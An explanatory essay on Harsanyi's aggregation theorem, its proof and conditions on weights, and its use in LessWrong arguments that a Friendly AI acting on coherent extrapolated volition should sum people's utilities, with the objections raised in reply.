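# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the case for an AI that sums people's utilities

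## What is the argument from Harsanyi's theorem to utilitarian AI?

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics, the study of which social arrangements are better than others. John Harsanyi proved it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that each person in a group has preferences between risky options that are consistent in a certain technical sense, that the group as a whole has a single ranking of options that is consistent in the same sense, and that this ranking never goes against a preference all members share. Then the group must rank options by a weighted sum, calculated for each option by multiplying a number that represents each person's preferences by a fixed weight for that person and adding the results.

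Harsanyi was writing about social welfare, but nothing in the mathematics requires the ranking to belong to a government. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, lists other cases where the theorem might apply, among them a family deciding for its members and an AI acting in the interest of a collection of humans. (Hänni adds that for quite a few items on the list it is far from obvious how the theorem applies, or whether it does.)

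One very capable AI system acts for a large population whose members want different things. If the system is to choose on their behalf using a single ranking of options, somebody has to decide how to combine their rankings into one. The problem came up early among writers on Friendly AI, a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others used for a powerful AI designed to be good for humanity. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky held that the builders of such a system should not directly impress their personal values on it, which leaves everyone else's values to combine. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, in so far as those wishes agree. This proposal is usually abbreviated as CEV.

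### The argument in four steps

A post by AlexMennen on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, applied Harsanyi's result directly to this problem. The argument of *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* comes to this:

1. Each person is VNM-rational, meaning that their preferences between risky options satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. (The letters stand for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set the theory out in the 1940s.)
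2. The AI should be VNM-rational too.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the AI should prefer it as well.
4. Therefore the AI must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

AlexMennen adds the technical condition that, for at least one pair of options, everyone strictly prefers the same one. Given that condition, the fourth line follows from the other three. Nobody in the debate contests the proof, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

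People often add a fifth line, that the AI must therefore be utilitarian. This does not follow from the mathematics, because "utility" in line four has a narrower meaning than most readers would guess. Most of the dispute about Harsanyi's theorem concerns whether anything else supports the fifth line.

### Lotteries and the measurement of utility

In this literature, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give the example of someone leaving for work when sun and rain are equally likely. Going without an umbrella is a lottery with an even chance of getting wet or staying dry. Taking the umbrella is also a lottery, though it has only one possible outcome.

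The axioms are conditions on how a person ranks lotteries. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both A and B does not change which one the person prefers. Continuity rules out infinitely strong preferences. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person can satisfy all four axioms, and so be VNM-rational, whatever they care about.

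We can build a numerical scale from such preferences, and the later argument depends on how we build it. Suppose a person likes bananas most, strawberries second and coconuts least (the fruits are Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's). We assign the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability p and otherwise a coconut, and adjust p until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at p = 0.5, the strawberry has a utility of 0.5. If she would trade the strawberry for a one-in-ten chance of a banana, its utility is at most 0.1, and she evidently likes bananas much more than strawberries.

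Numbers found this way are called VNM utilities. The person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. To see why, suppose the strawberry has utility 0.5 and an apple 0.2, and a coin toss decides which she gets. The strawberry is as good to her as a 50% chance of a banana, and the apple is as good as a 20% chance of one. Replacing each fruit with its equivalent gamble turns the coin toss into a gamble that gives a banana with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 and a coconut otherwise. So the coin toss has utility 0.35, which is also the average of 0.5 and 0.2.

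The choice of 1 and 0 for the end points was arbitrary. With the banana at 100 and the coconut at 20, the strawberry moves to 60, and every prediction about her choices stays the same. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 80, plus 20. Multiplying a utility scale by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and a person's preferences determine her scale only up to such a transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. All her scales have the same relative spacing, so the strawberry is always halfway between the other two.

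This spacing makes VNM utility cardinal, whereas an ordinal scale records only the order in which a person ranks things, so that 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 1000 carry the same information. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an encyclopedia entry, explains what a comparison of differences amounts to in behaviour. A person's gain in going from A to A′ is larger than the gain in going from B to B′ exactly when

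½U(A′) + ½U(B) > ½U(B′) + ½U(A),

and that inequality holds exactly when the person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. Any method for giving sizes to the differences between outcomes for one person, beyond their order, is a cardinalization. Choices between gambles supply one. Whether they supply the right one for ethics is a separate matter.

### Comparing one person with another

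Everything so far concerns a single person. In the same entry, Harsanyi imagines having a ticket to a Mozart concert that he cannot use and deciding which friend to give it to. He would surely ask who would enjoy it most. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement of whether one person would gain more than, less than or as much as another. He distinguishes comparing gains from comparing levels, such as which friend is worse off to begin with. Adding up utilities requires only comparing gains.

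VNM utility does not provide a way to compare utility between people. Each person's scale comes from that person's own choices between gambles. If two people's scales both run from 0 to 1, that is because someone chose those end points, and it gives no reason to think that the difference between the worst and best outcomes is equally large for both people. Comparisons between people therefore need some basis other than the gambles. Harsanyi thought such comparisons were fallible but meaningful, and he accused economists influenced by logical positivism of exaggerating the difficulty of making them.

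The weights in the sum therefore have no meaning on their own. Doubling all of someone's utilities and halving her weight leaves the ranking the same, so a weight of 2 does not show that the AI cares twice as much about her until someone has specified the scale of her utilities.

### Respect for unanimity

The third premise looks almost too weak to matter, because a whole population rarely agrees on anything. Its strength comes from applying it to lotteries. Suppose an AI must decide what a town builds on a vacant plot, and the town has two residents, Ruth and Sam, with these utilities:

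| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Ruth and Sam disagree about every pair of buildings. Each building is Pareto optimal, meaning that any available alternative that is better for one of them is worse for the other. If a coin toss between the park and the pool is added as an option, it has an expected utility of 0.5 for each of them, and both would rather have the library for certain. The ex ante Pareto condition, which applies to preferences before anyone knows how the coin will land, requires the AI to prefer the library to the coin toss too.

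Suppose the AI's designers try to be even-handed by having it rank the park and the pool as equally good and the library below both. This ranking violates no unanimous preference between buildings. But a VNM-rational AI that is indifferent between the park and the pool must also be indifferent between either of them and the coin toss. It therefore ranks the toss above the library, while everyone in town prefers the library, so the premises rule out this ranking. A weighted sum with positive weights avoids the conflict, because the library is better than the toss for both people and so has a higher total. The premises permit either the library or the park to win, depending on the weights. With equal weights on these scales, the library wins with 1.2, against 1 each for the park and the pool. If Ruth's weight is 2 and Sam's is 1, the park wins with 2, against 1.8 for the library.

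### What utilitarianism adds

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, divides textbook utilitarianism into three parts. The first is an account of what makes a life go well (for the classical utilitarians, pleasure and the absence of pain), the second is the claim that the goodness of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, and the third is the claim that one ought to bring about the best outcome. Harsanyi's theorem bears on the second. It is compatible with different accounts of well-being, and it ranks outcomes without settling whether anyone is obliged to pursue the best one. So "utilitarianism" here means only the view that one outcome is better than another when its total well-being is greater, with everyone counted equally.

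Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over all the people affected, but Greaves observes that he gives no reason for summing them rather than combining them in some other way. On why we should sum, Mill wrote little more than that the general happiness is a good to the aggregate of all persons. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say that Sidgwick and, in the twentieth century, Hare also took summing for granted.

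One serious alternative is prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, writes it as a sum that first applies a function to each person's well-being, one that increases more slowly as well-being rises. If that function is the square root, two people at 5 have a total of about 4.5, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have a total of about 3.2. A plain sum gives 10 in both cases and so ranks them equally.

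By Broome's account, many economists came to think that welfare must rest on preferences and that preferences offer no basis for comparing one person's welfare with another's. In large areas of welfare economics, all that survived of utilitarianism was the Pareto principle, which Broome calls "very weak and fairly useless" as a moral theory. Harsanyi, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on game theory, instead defended utilitarianism. Mongin and Pivato (2018) credit his articles of 1953 and 1955 with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty. The 1953 article contains an early form of his Impartial Observer Theorem, a separate argument about what someone would prefer given an equal chance of being each member of society. The 1955 article contains the Aggregation Theorem, which derives a sum of people's utilities from little more than the Pareto principle and the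 theory of rational choice under risk.

In *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some friends choose a restaurant by scoring how much they would enjoy each one, perhaps 10 for a favourite and −5 for a place they hate, and going wherever the total is highest. The post presents Harsanyi's theorem as showing that this is the only reasonable way for a group to decide. But the friends' scores measure enjoyment on a shared scale, while the theorem's utilities represent which gambles each friend would accept, on scales that have not been made comparable. Using the theorem to justify adding up the friends' scores requires a reason to think that VNM utility tracks how much better off people are as well as which outcomes they prefer, and a reason to choose weights that count everyone's well-being equally. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark deny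 that Harsanyi supplied what was needed. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen accepted the mathematics but regarded the Aggregation Theorem as "primarily a representation theorem", a result about how one can write a ranking down in numbers.

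## What does the theorem say, and how is it proved?

The representation Sen had in mind is a single equation that expresses the group's utility in terms of its members' utilities. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes the setting, in which the options are all the lotteries over a finite list of outcomes. Each person has one ranking of these lotteries, and so does the group. The population is finite and fixed, so the theorem does not apply to choices that affect who will exist.

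Economists call this a single-profile result, a profile being a complete list of the members' preferences. The theorem concerns one profile at a time and leaves open how the weights would change if somebody's preferences did. (Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a version that covers many profiles at once.)

### The formal statement

Number the people from 1 to n. Write Uᵢ(p) for person i's expected utility from a lottery p, and W(p) for the group's. The premises are:

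1. Each person is VNM-rational, with VNM utility Uᵢ.
2. The group is VNM-rational, with VNM utility W.
3. For any two lotteries p and q, if Uᵢ(p) = Uᵢ(q) for every person i, then W(p) = W(q).

It follows that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The numbers a₁ to aₙ are the weights. The constant b raises or lowers every lottery's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The equation is a substantive claim because the same weights apply to every lottery.

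The third premise, Pareto indifference, is that if everyone in a group is indifferent between two options, the group is too. If nobody in a town minds whether the benches are blue or green, for example, the town's ranking must place the two colors equally. This premise is weaker than the condition in the four-step argument because it constrains the group only when everyone is exactly indifferent. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi worked with this version in 1955 and suggested a stronger one in a footnote. He saw it as a statement of individualism, which leaves no room in the group's ranking for "the separate interests of a superindividual state".

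The theorem also assumes that the members and the group all use the same probabilities, because each lottery comes with its probabilities specified. Mongin and Pivato explain what happens in Leonard Savage's theory of choice, where each person has their own probabilities. Suppose two people and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, the group respects the Pareto principle, and the two people agree about at least one pair of options. If the two have different utilities, these conditions can all hold only if they have identical probabilities.

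If Ruth and Sam agree on the probability of rain, the group's expected utility is that probability times the weighted sum of their utilities if it rains, plus the remaining probability times the weighted sum if it stays dry. If they disagree, Ruth's utilities are multiplied by her probabilities and Sam's by his, so the group has no single probability of rain that applies to both.

### The proof

Moving from any lottery q to any other lottery p makes some outcomes more probable and others less. Because person i is VNM-rational, we can calculate the effect on her by multiplying each change in probability by her utility for that outcome and adding up the results. We call this sum Δᵢ, which equals Uᵢ(p) − Uᵢ(q), and call the group's change ΔW. Pareto indifference is the condition that ΔW is zero whenever every Δᵢ is zero.

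**The group's change depends only on the members' changes.** Suppose that the move from q to p changes each person's expected utility by exactly as much as some other move, from q′ to p′. Then for every person

Uᵢ(p) + Uᵢ(q′) = Uᵢ(p′) + Uᵢ(q).

Halving both sides shows that everyone is indifferent between an even chance of p or q′ and an even chance of p′ or q. By Pareto indifference the group is indifferent too, so W(p) + W(q′) = W(p′) + W(q). W therefore changes by the same amount in both moves, which means that ΔW depends only on Δ₁ to Δₙ.

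**The dependence is linear.** If we go only halfway from q to p, stopping at an even chance of each, every member's change is half as large, and so is the group's. The same holds for any other fraction. If we let a coin decide between two moves, every member's change is the average of the changes that the two moves would have produced, and again so is the group's. A quantity that depends on n numbers, and that scales and averages along with them in this way, has the form

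ΔW = a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + … + aₙΔₙ.

**The weights for changes are also the weights for levels.** We fix any lottery r and apply the last equation to the move from r to p. The terms that involve r are the same for every p, so we can collect them into the constant b, which gives the equation in the theorem.

Hänni gives a short version of the argument using linear algebra, in which each utility function is a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If the group's list is not a linear combination of the members' lists and a constant list, then part of it is at right angles to all of those lists. If we start from the lottery that gives every outcome the same probability and shift the probabilities slightly in the direction of that part, the group's expected utility changes but no member's does, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

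Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum in a small case where one can see which indifference it comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and each of them regards a coconut as the worst fruit. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the other, exactly one of them gets the fruit they like, and the toss decides who. Ann has an even chance of her apple in both gambles and Bob has an even chance of his strawberry, so each is indifferent, and the group must be as well. Now give the outcome with two coconuts a value of zero. The first gamble is worth half the value of both getting their fruit. The second is worth half the value of Ann alone getting hers plus half the value of Bob alone getting his. Since the gambles are equally good, the value of both getting their fruit is the sum of the two separate values. (Someone who cares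 about equality may want to stop the argument at the indifference, since the first gamble always treats Ann and Bob alike and the second never does.)

The result also holds approximately when the third premise is slightly violated. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a group violates the Pareto conditions by at most a set amount, its utility lies within half that amount of some weighted sum of individual utilities. So an AI that respected unanimity almost perfectly would still come close to maximizing a weighted sum.

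### The signs of the weights

The proof does not show that the weights are positive. Hänni points out that a group whose utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities satisfies Pareto indifference. Such a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, but otherwise it prefers outcomes that give them a lower total utility. To exclude this, we need a condition that also applies when members have preferences. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) works out what each of the usual conditions guarantees, and Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* condenses Weymark's results on the same question into one theorem.

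| Condition | What it requires of the group | Weights it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between p and q, so is the group | Any sign |
| Pareto weak preference | If everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the group | None negative |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers p to q, so does the group | None negative and at least one positive, provided that everyone strictly agrees about some pair |
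| Strong Pareto | Pareto indifference, and if someone prefers p to q while nobody prefers q, the group prefers p | All positive |

The signs of the weights are easy to derive when some choice matters to only one person. Suppose Ruth prefers p to q and everyone else is indifferent. Moving from q to p changes only Ruth's utility, so the group's utility changes by her weight multiplied by her gain. Pareto weak preference rules out a loss for the group, so her weight cannot be negative. Strong Pareto requires a gain, so her weight must be positive. De Meyer and Mongin prove the general case, where such a choice may not exist, with a geometric argument about separating convex sets.

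The proviso for weak Pareto is the technical condition that AlexMennen added to the four-step argument. De Meyer and Mongin give two abstract examples of what goes wrong without it, restated here for the town. In the first, Ruth and Sam have opposite preferences about everything, and the town ranks buildings by height, which neither of them cares about. Ruth and Sam never both prefer the same option, so weak Pareto never applies and the town satisfies it trivially. Yet the town's ranking is unrelated to either resident's utility, and no choice of weights will produce it. In the second example, Sam is indifferent between all options, and the town ranks everything in the reverse of Ruth's order. Weak Pareto never applies because Sam never strictly prefers anything. Pareto indifference holds, but Ruth's weight is negative.

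Even with the proviso, the four-step argument allows an AI to serve only one person. Its third line is weak Pareto, which permits weights of zero. An AI that did whatever Ruth wanted and ignored everyone else would satisfy every premise, since Ruth prefers whatever everyone prefers. Strong Pareto rules out this dictatorship, but it sets no minimum above zero for the other weights. An AI could still satisfy it by giving Ruth a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of one in a billion, on whatever scales we have chosen.

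### When the weights are unique

Suppose the town has a third resident, Tom, whose utilities are the same as Ruth's. If the town ranks options by 2 × Ruth + Sam, then Ruth + Tom + Sam and 3 × Ruth − Tom + Sam give the same ranking. Strong Pareto guarantees that at least one formula for the ranking has only positive weights, but others may not. Nobody could tell from the town's choices whether it gives Tom any weight or just gives Ruth more.

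A condition called Independent Prospects removes this slack. It requires that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Given such a pair for Ruth, her weight is the difference in the group's utility between the two lotteries divided by the difference in hers. Once we have chosen a utility scale for each person, the weights are then unique up to a common factor. Harsanyi relied on this condition implicitly in his proof, as d'Aspremont and Mongin observe in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, but Zoltan Domotor and Kim Border later showed that the weighted sum follows without it.

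Independent Prospects can fail when there are few outcomes. With three outcomes, a lottery has only two probabilities that can vary freely, because the third is whatever remains. The weights can then be unique for at most two people. If a thousand residents choose among a park, a library and a pool, many different sets of weights give the same ranking. For the weights of n people to be unique, there must be at least n + 1 outcomes. We can meet this requirement by describing outcomes in more detail, for example by including what each resident ate for breakfast.

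### An AI that looks after the worse off

A natural alternative to adding people's utilities is to give priority to whoever has least. Suppose Ruth and Sam have comparable utility scales, since otherwise it would be meaningless to say that one has less than the other. They face three outcomes, X, Y and Z, with these utilities.

| | X | Y | Z | Even chance of X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
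| Sam | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The AI scores each outcome by the lower of the two utilities and each lottery by its expected score. It therefore picks the compromise, Z, even though Ruth and Sam would each rather have the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to both of them. In the earlier example, by contrast, the library was better for both residents than a toss between the park and the pool.

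If neither weight is negative and at least one is positive, no weighted sum puts Z first. If Ruth's weight is a and Sam's is c, then X scores a, Y scores c, and Z scores 0.4(a + c). The average of X's and Y's scores is 0.5(a + c), which is higher than Z's score because a + c is positive. X or Y must score at least that average, so at least one of them beats Z.

The AI is VNM-rational because it maximizes the expected value of a number attached to each outcome. With only these three outcomes, it also satisfies Pareto indifference, so there must be weights that describe its ranking. The weights are −2 for each person. The AI's score equals 2 − 2 × (Ruth's utility + Sam's utility), which is 0 for X, 0 for Y and 0.4 for Z. Among these options, an AI designed to protect the worse off makes the same choices as one designed to minimize total utility.

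The equivalence no longer holds if we add a fourth outcome, V, worth 0.5 to each of them. Ruth and Sam are both indifferent between V and the coin toss, but the AI scores V at 0.5 and the toss at 0. It therefore violates Pareto indifference, and no weighted sum of their utilities represents its preferences, even if the weights can be negative or zero.

We can use the same outcomes to see what each premise contributes.

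The expected-minimum AI is acceptable if we apply the Pareto condition only to outcomes that are certain. We don't have to give up the condition altogether, because here, as with the three buildings, Ruth and Sam agree only when gambles are involved.

If we keep the Pareto condition but no longer require the group to be VNM-rational, the AI can instead work out each person's expected utility first and then take the lower of the two. The coin toss now scores 0.5 and Z scores 0.4, so the AI agrees with Ruth and Sam. Whenever both people strictly prefer one lottery to another, the lower of their expected utilities is also higher for the lottery they prefer, so weak Pareto holds. But the AI's ranking violates the independence axiom, because the AI is indifferent between X and Y, which each score 0, yet prefers an even chance of X or Y to either one.

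This affects how to read the warning in AlexMennen's post that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead a Friendly AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. The warning is right about an AI that is VNM-rational. An AI that violates independence can respect unanimity in every single comparison, though it may get into trouble over time. Suppose that it tosses the coin and the result is X. It now prefers Z, at 0.4, to X, at 0. If it is still free to switch, it will do so, and the same happens if the result is Y. Ruth and Sam end up with 0.4 each, although the AI and both of them preferred the toss. (Whether an AI must commit itself to one fixed weighted sum to avoid results of this kind is the subject of a related theorem about Pareto-optimal policies.)

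The remaining premise is that the members are VNM-rational. Suppose instead that Ruth and Sam each judge a gamble by the worst outcome it could bring them. This violates independence. Ruth prefers X to Z, but she is indifferent between an even chance of X or Y and an even chance of Z or Y, because both gambles could leave her with 0. Ruth and Sam both value the toss between X and Y at 0, so both prefer Z for certain. The expected-minimum AI, which picks Z, now does what they want. Over all lotteries on X, Y and Z, it never goes against a strict preference that Ruth and Sam share, so it satisfies weak Pareto while remaining VNM-rational itself.

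### The Impartial Observer Theorem

Two years before the Aggregation Theorem, Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, sketched a different argument for summing utilities. An observer ranks lotteries for a society without knowing which of its members she will be, and she gives each possibility the same probability. If she turns out to be Sam, she will have his preferences as well as his circumstances. Mongin and Pivato set out the mature version of the argument with three premises. First, the observer is VNM-rational about lotteries over positions such as "Ruth's life in X" and "Sam's life in Y". Second, when she compares two options for the same person, she accepts that person's own VNM-rational preference. Third, one lottery is better for society than another exactly when she would prefer an equal chance of being anyone under the first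 to an equal chance of being anyone under the second. She therefore ranks lotteries by average utility, W(p) = (1/n)(U₁(p) + … + Uₙ(p)). If Ruth's and Sam's utilities are on her scale, X and Y are each worth 0.5 to her and Z is worth 0.4. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi held that the average followed "without any additional ethical postulates".

The equal weights come from the equal chances, which have no counterpart in the Aggregation Theorem. But the observer has to compare being Ruth in X with being Sam in Y, while the Aggregation Theorem requires nobody to compare one person's life with another's. Like any weight, the factor 1/n depends on a choice of scales, and here her comparisons determine the scales. Harsanyi thought the Impartial Observer Theorem told us more about the nature of morality, but that the Aggregation Theorem had the advantage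 of philosophical assumptions that were "almost trivial". In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) reconstructs the argument and criticizes its premises. One difficulty is that people may not be able to take on another person's preferences completely. In Mongin and Pivato's example, Alice can adopt some of what mattered to Cleopatra or to Shakespeare, but presumably not all of it. Another difficulty, which Prasanta Pattanaik noticed in 1968, is that the observer applies her own attitude to risk to the gamble over whose life she will have, so two observers who differ only in how cautious they are can rank the same policies differently.

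## Who used the theorem to argue for summing people's utilities in an AI?

Yudkowsky's 2004 document on coherent extrapolated volition does not cite Harsanyi or propose summing utilities. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with no strong disagreement to counter it. The strength of a preference would matter as well as the number of people who held it. If 60% of humanity had a weak, confused preference for something and 10% had a strong, clear preference against it, the 10% might prevail.

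That much is compatible with adding up weighted utilities. But Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to authorize one, and he wanted the AI to act only where people's wishes converge. An AI that maximizes a sum would instead go ahead with any plan that raises the utility of one half of humanity by 10.1 and lowers that of the other half by 10. And an AI that sometimes finds no answer in people's wishes may not have a complete ranking of options, which the VNM axioms require. Harsanyi's theorem therefore does not apply to CEV as Yudkowsky described it unless somebody adds the requirement that the AI have a single utility function.

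Some people in these circles knew the theorem before anyone connected it to CEV. In the unpublished *An intuitive explanation of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, Beckstead (2010) worked through the case of two people and then of several. The piece concerns ethics in general and lists the equal importance of everyone's well-being as a separate assumption, which is needed because Harsanyi's premises permit unequal weights.

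Others used similar premises without mentioning Harsanyi. In January 2011, someone on a decision theory mailing list proposed that agents with different goals could agree on a procedure, possibly involving coin flips, that ends with a single VNM-rational AI and gives each agent an agreed expected utility. The proposer later recalled this in a LessWrong comment and did not mention Harsanyi when describing it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who also wrote on LessWrong, had his own theorem about Pareto-optimal policies.

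### AlexMennen's argument

AlexMennen added the missing requirement in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which assumes from the start that the AI must merge everyone's preferences into a single utility function. The post appeared no later than 12 January 2013, when the LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, which restates Armstrong's result, linked to it.

AlexMennen writes that the obvious way to combine preferences is to put everyone's utility functions on an agreed scale and add them. Many people dislike this because of utility monsters. These are imaginary beings, named by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who get so much more utility out of resources than anyone else that maximizing the sum would mean giving them everything. AlexMennen replies that these people had "better learn to like it", because any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is bad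 for everyone in the population.

The post's three axioms are that the people and the AI are all VNM-rational, that the AI respects unanimous preferences, and, as a technical condition, that everyone strictly prefers the same option in at least one pair.

AlexMennen defends the first assumption on the grounds that people widely agree the VNM axioms are necessary for any rational agent, and the second on the grounds that there is something ridiculous about a group that fails to prefer what each of its members prefers. The third only ensures that the second can be violated. AlexMennen expects the third to hold almost always, because it holds whenever nobody's utility function is a weighted combination of other people's, and such combinations are very unlikely when there are enough possible outcomes. Even someone who wants to thwart another person cares about a few other things, so their utility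 function isn't simply the opposite of that person's.

Harsanyi's own premise concerned indifference, so the post needs a bridge from shared preferences to shared indifference. Suppose that everyone is indifferent between blue and green benches but the AI prefers green. By the third axiom there is something everyone prefers to something else, say a free lunch to a flood. Now compare two gambles:

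- blue benches, with a small chance of a free lunch instead
- green benches, with the same small chance of a flood instead

Every person prefers the first gamble, so by the second axiom the AI must prefer it too. But if the chance is small enough, the AI's preference for green outweighs whatever it loses in the flood, and it picks the second gamble. So the AI cannot have that preference. AlexMennen allows one harmless exception. The AI may use the color to break exact ties, because a preference too weak to justify any risk doesn't show up in its utility function.

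### The rejection of a term for equality

AlexMennen expects readers to ask for a term for equality in the AI's utility function, and replies that equality is good only because people are risk averse, which their individual utility functions already reflect. Whether they do depends on what VNM utility measures. AlexMennen also argues on mathematical grounds that if designers add a separate term for equality, they risk an AI that makes a choice humanity unanimously rejects.

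The mathematics is right, and it holds however small the term is. Suppose an AI scores each outcome by adding Ruth's and Sam's utilities and subtracting a tenth of the gap between them. An outcome that gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other scores 0.9. A coin toss to decide who gets the 1 also scores 0.9, because the AI averages the scores of the two results. A compromise worth 0.46 to each has no gap and scores 0.92, so the AI picks the compromise. Ruth and Sam would both rather have the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the designers reduce the penalty to a hundredth of the gap, the AI will still choose compromises worth between 0.495 and 0.5 to each over the toss, even though both people would prefer the toss.

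AlexMennen asks whether an equality term is important enough to accept that. Some egalitarians would say yes. The toss is certain to leave one person with everything, and they may think avoiding this is worth a loss of 0.04 to each person.

The post adds that intuitions about equality are untrustworthy here, because VNM utility has a precise technical meaning and twice as much of it need not be twice as much goodness. This is a fair warning to egalitarians, who may be picturing two people with unequal well-being when the numbers describe something else. The same warning applies to anyone who reads the sum of VNM utilities as total well-being, though the post doesn't say so.

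A commenter pointed out another way the sum can include equality. If some of the people whose utilities are summed care about fairness, the sum includes fairness to the extent that they do, and a designer who wants more of it can give those people larger weights. Under the theorem, an AI can therefore value equality, but only in a way that someone it serves does.

### How LessWrong received the argument

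Nobody in the comments refuted the theorem, though one person tried at length. The attempt used three people, four outcomes, and an AI with the utilities in the last row:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Charlie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only pair of outcomes on which all three people have the same strict preference is Z over W, and there the AI agrees with them. So it seems to satisfy the axioms, and the commenter thought that its utilities were plainly not a weighted sum of the others. The answer in the thread was that the second axiom applies to gambles too. An even chance of X or Y is worth at least 0.5 to each of the three, so they all prefer it to W, while the AI values both at 0. The commenter had read "choice" as meaning a certain outcome, and conceded. (Neither side noticed that the AI's utilities are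 in fact a weighted sum. They equal Alice's plus Bob's minus Charlie's. The second axiom rules this AI out because Charlie's weight is negative.)

The more damaging comments did not dispute the proof. One reader thought AlexMennen was overselling the theorem. The reader wrote that if somebody dislikes the conclusion of a valid argument, one should ask which premise they reject rather than tell them that the mathematics rules out their view. The reader also proposed using the theorem to test people who wanted to work on Friendly AI. Some would say that of course the AI has to be designed that way, while others would start looking for a way to break the result, and a research team needs at least a few people who do the latter.

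AlexMennen agreed and edited the post. The edit also made explicit the assumption that the population and its preferences are fixed. If the AI instead serves whoever exists at the time, people have an incentive to create others who share their values, and to modify or destroy those who don't. A commenter suggested counting everyone alive when the singularity occurs (when AI far surpasses humans). Another replied that this would reward killing people with different values beforehand, and commenters then discussed whether one country might launch a nuclear attack on another just before the deadline. The theorem doesn't solve these problems, because someone must decide whose utilities to count before summing them.

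Another reader asked why the possibility of a bad choice should be decisive, and how likely and how harmful such a choice would be. Someone replied by imagining that an AI that sometimes goes against everyone is patched with a special rule, "if one option is best in expectation for every person, take it". It is hard to deny that the patch would be an improvement, but the patched AI would no longer be VNM-rational. The person replying took this as a serious criticism of the original AI, which would be worse than an irrational one. That's a good reason to prefer the patched AI to the original, but not to prefer a weighted sum to the patched AI, which respects unanimity wherever the rule applies without maximizing a sum.

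Much therefore depends on whether the AI has to be VNM-rational, and several commenters challenged that premise on grounds of fairness. One imagined six people who want a slice of pie that cannot be divided. Rolling a die seems fairer than giving the pie to one of them. But a VNM-rational AI never prefers a lottery to every one of its possible results, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of the results' utilities and so cannot exceed all of them. The commenter concluded that most ways of combining preferences violate the first axiom, and that this is "not inherently horrible".

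In a related example, one agent cares only that at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another only that at least 90% becomes staples. Without a Friendly AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. If the AI makes paperclips, the staple agent's chance falls from 30% to zero, so that agent has a reason to shut the project down. Tossing a coin to decide between paperclips and staples gives each agent a 50% chance, which both prefer to fighting. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off in expectation therefore has to prefer the coin toss to making either paperclips or staples for certain, which no VNM-rational AI does.

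Some readers thought the requirement was unreasonable because it protects people who benefit from harming others, such as a kidnapper who would be worse off if the AI freed the victim. The person who had raised the example replied that this depends on what CEV is for. If it is an act of altruism, its builders may ignore the kidnapper's complaint, but if it is a bargain among people who could each obstruct the project, they may have to consider anyone with the power to stop it.

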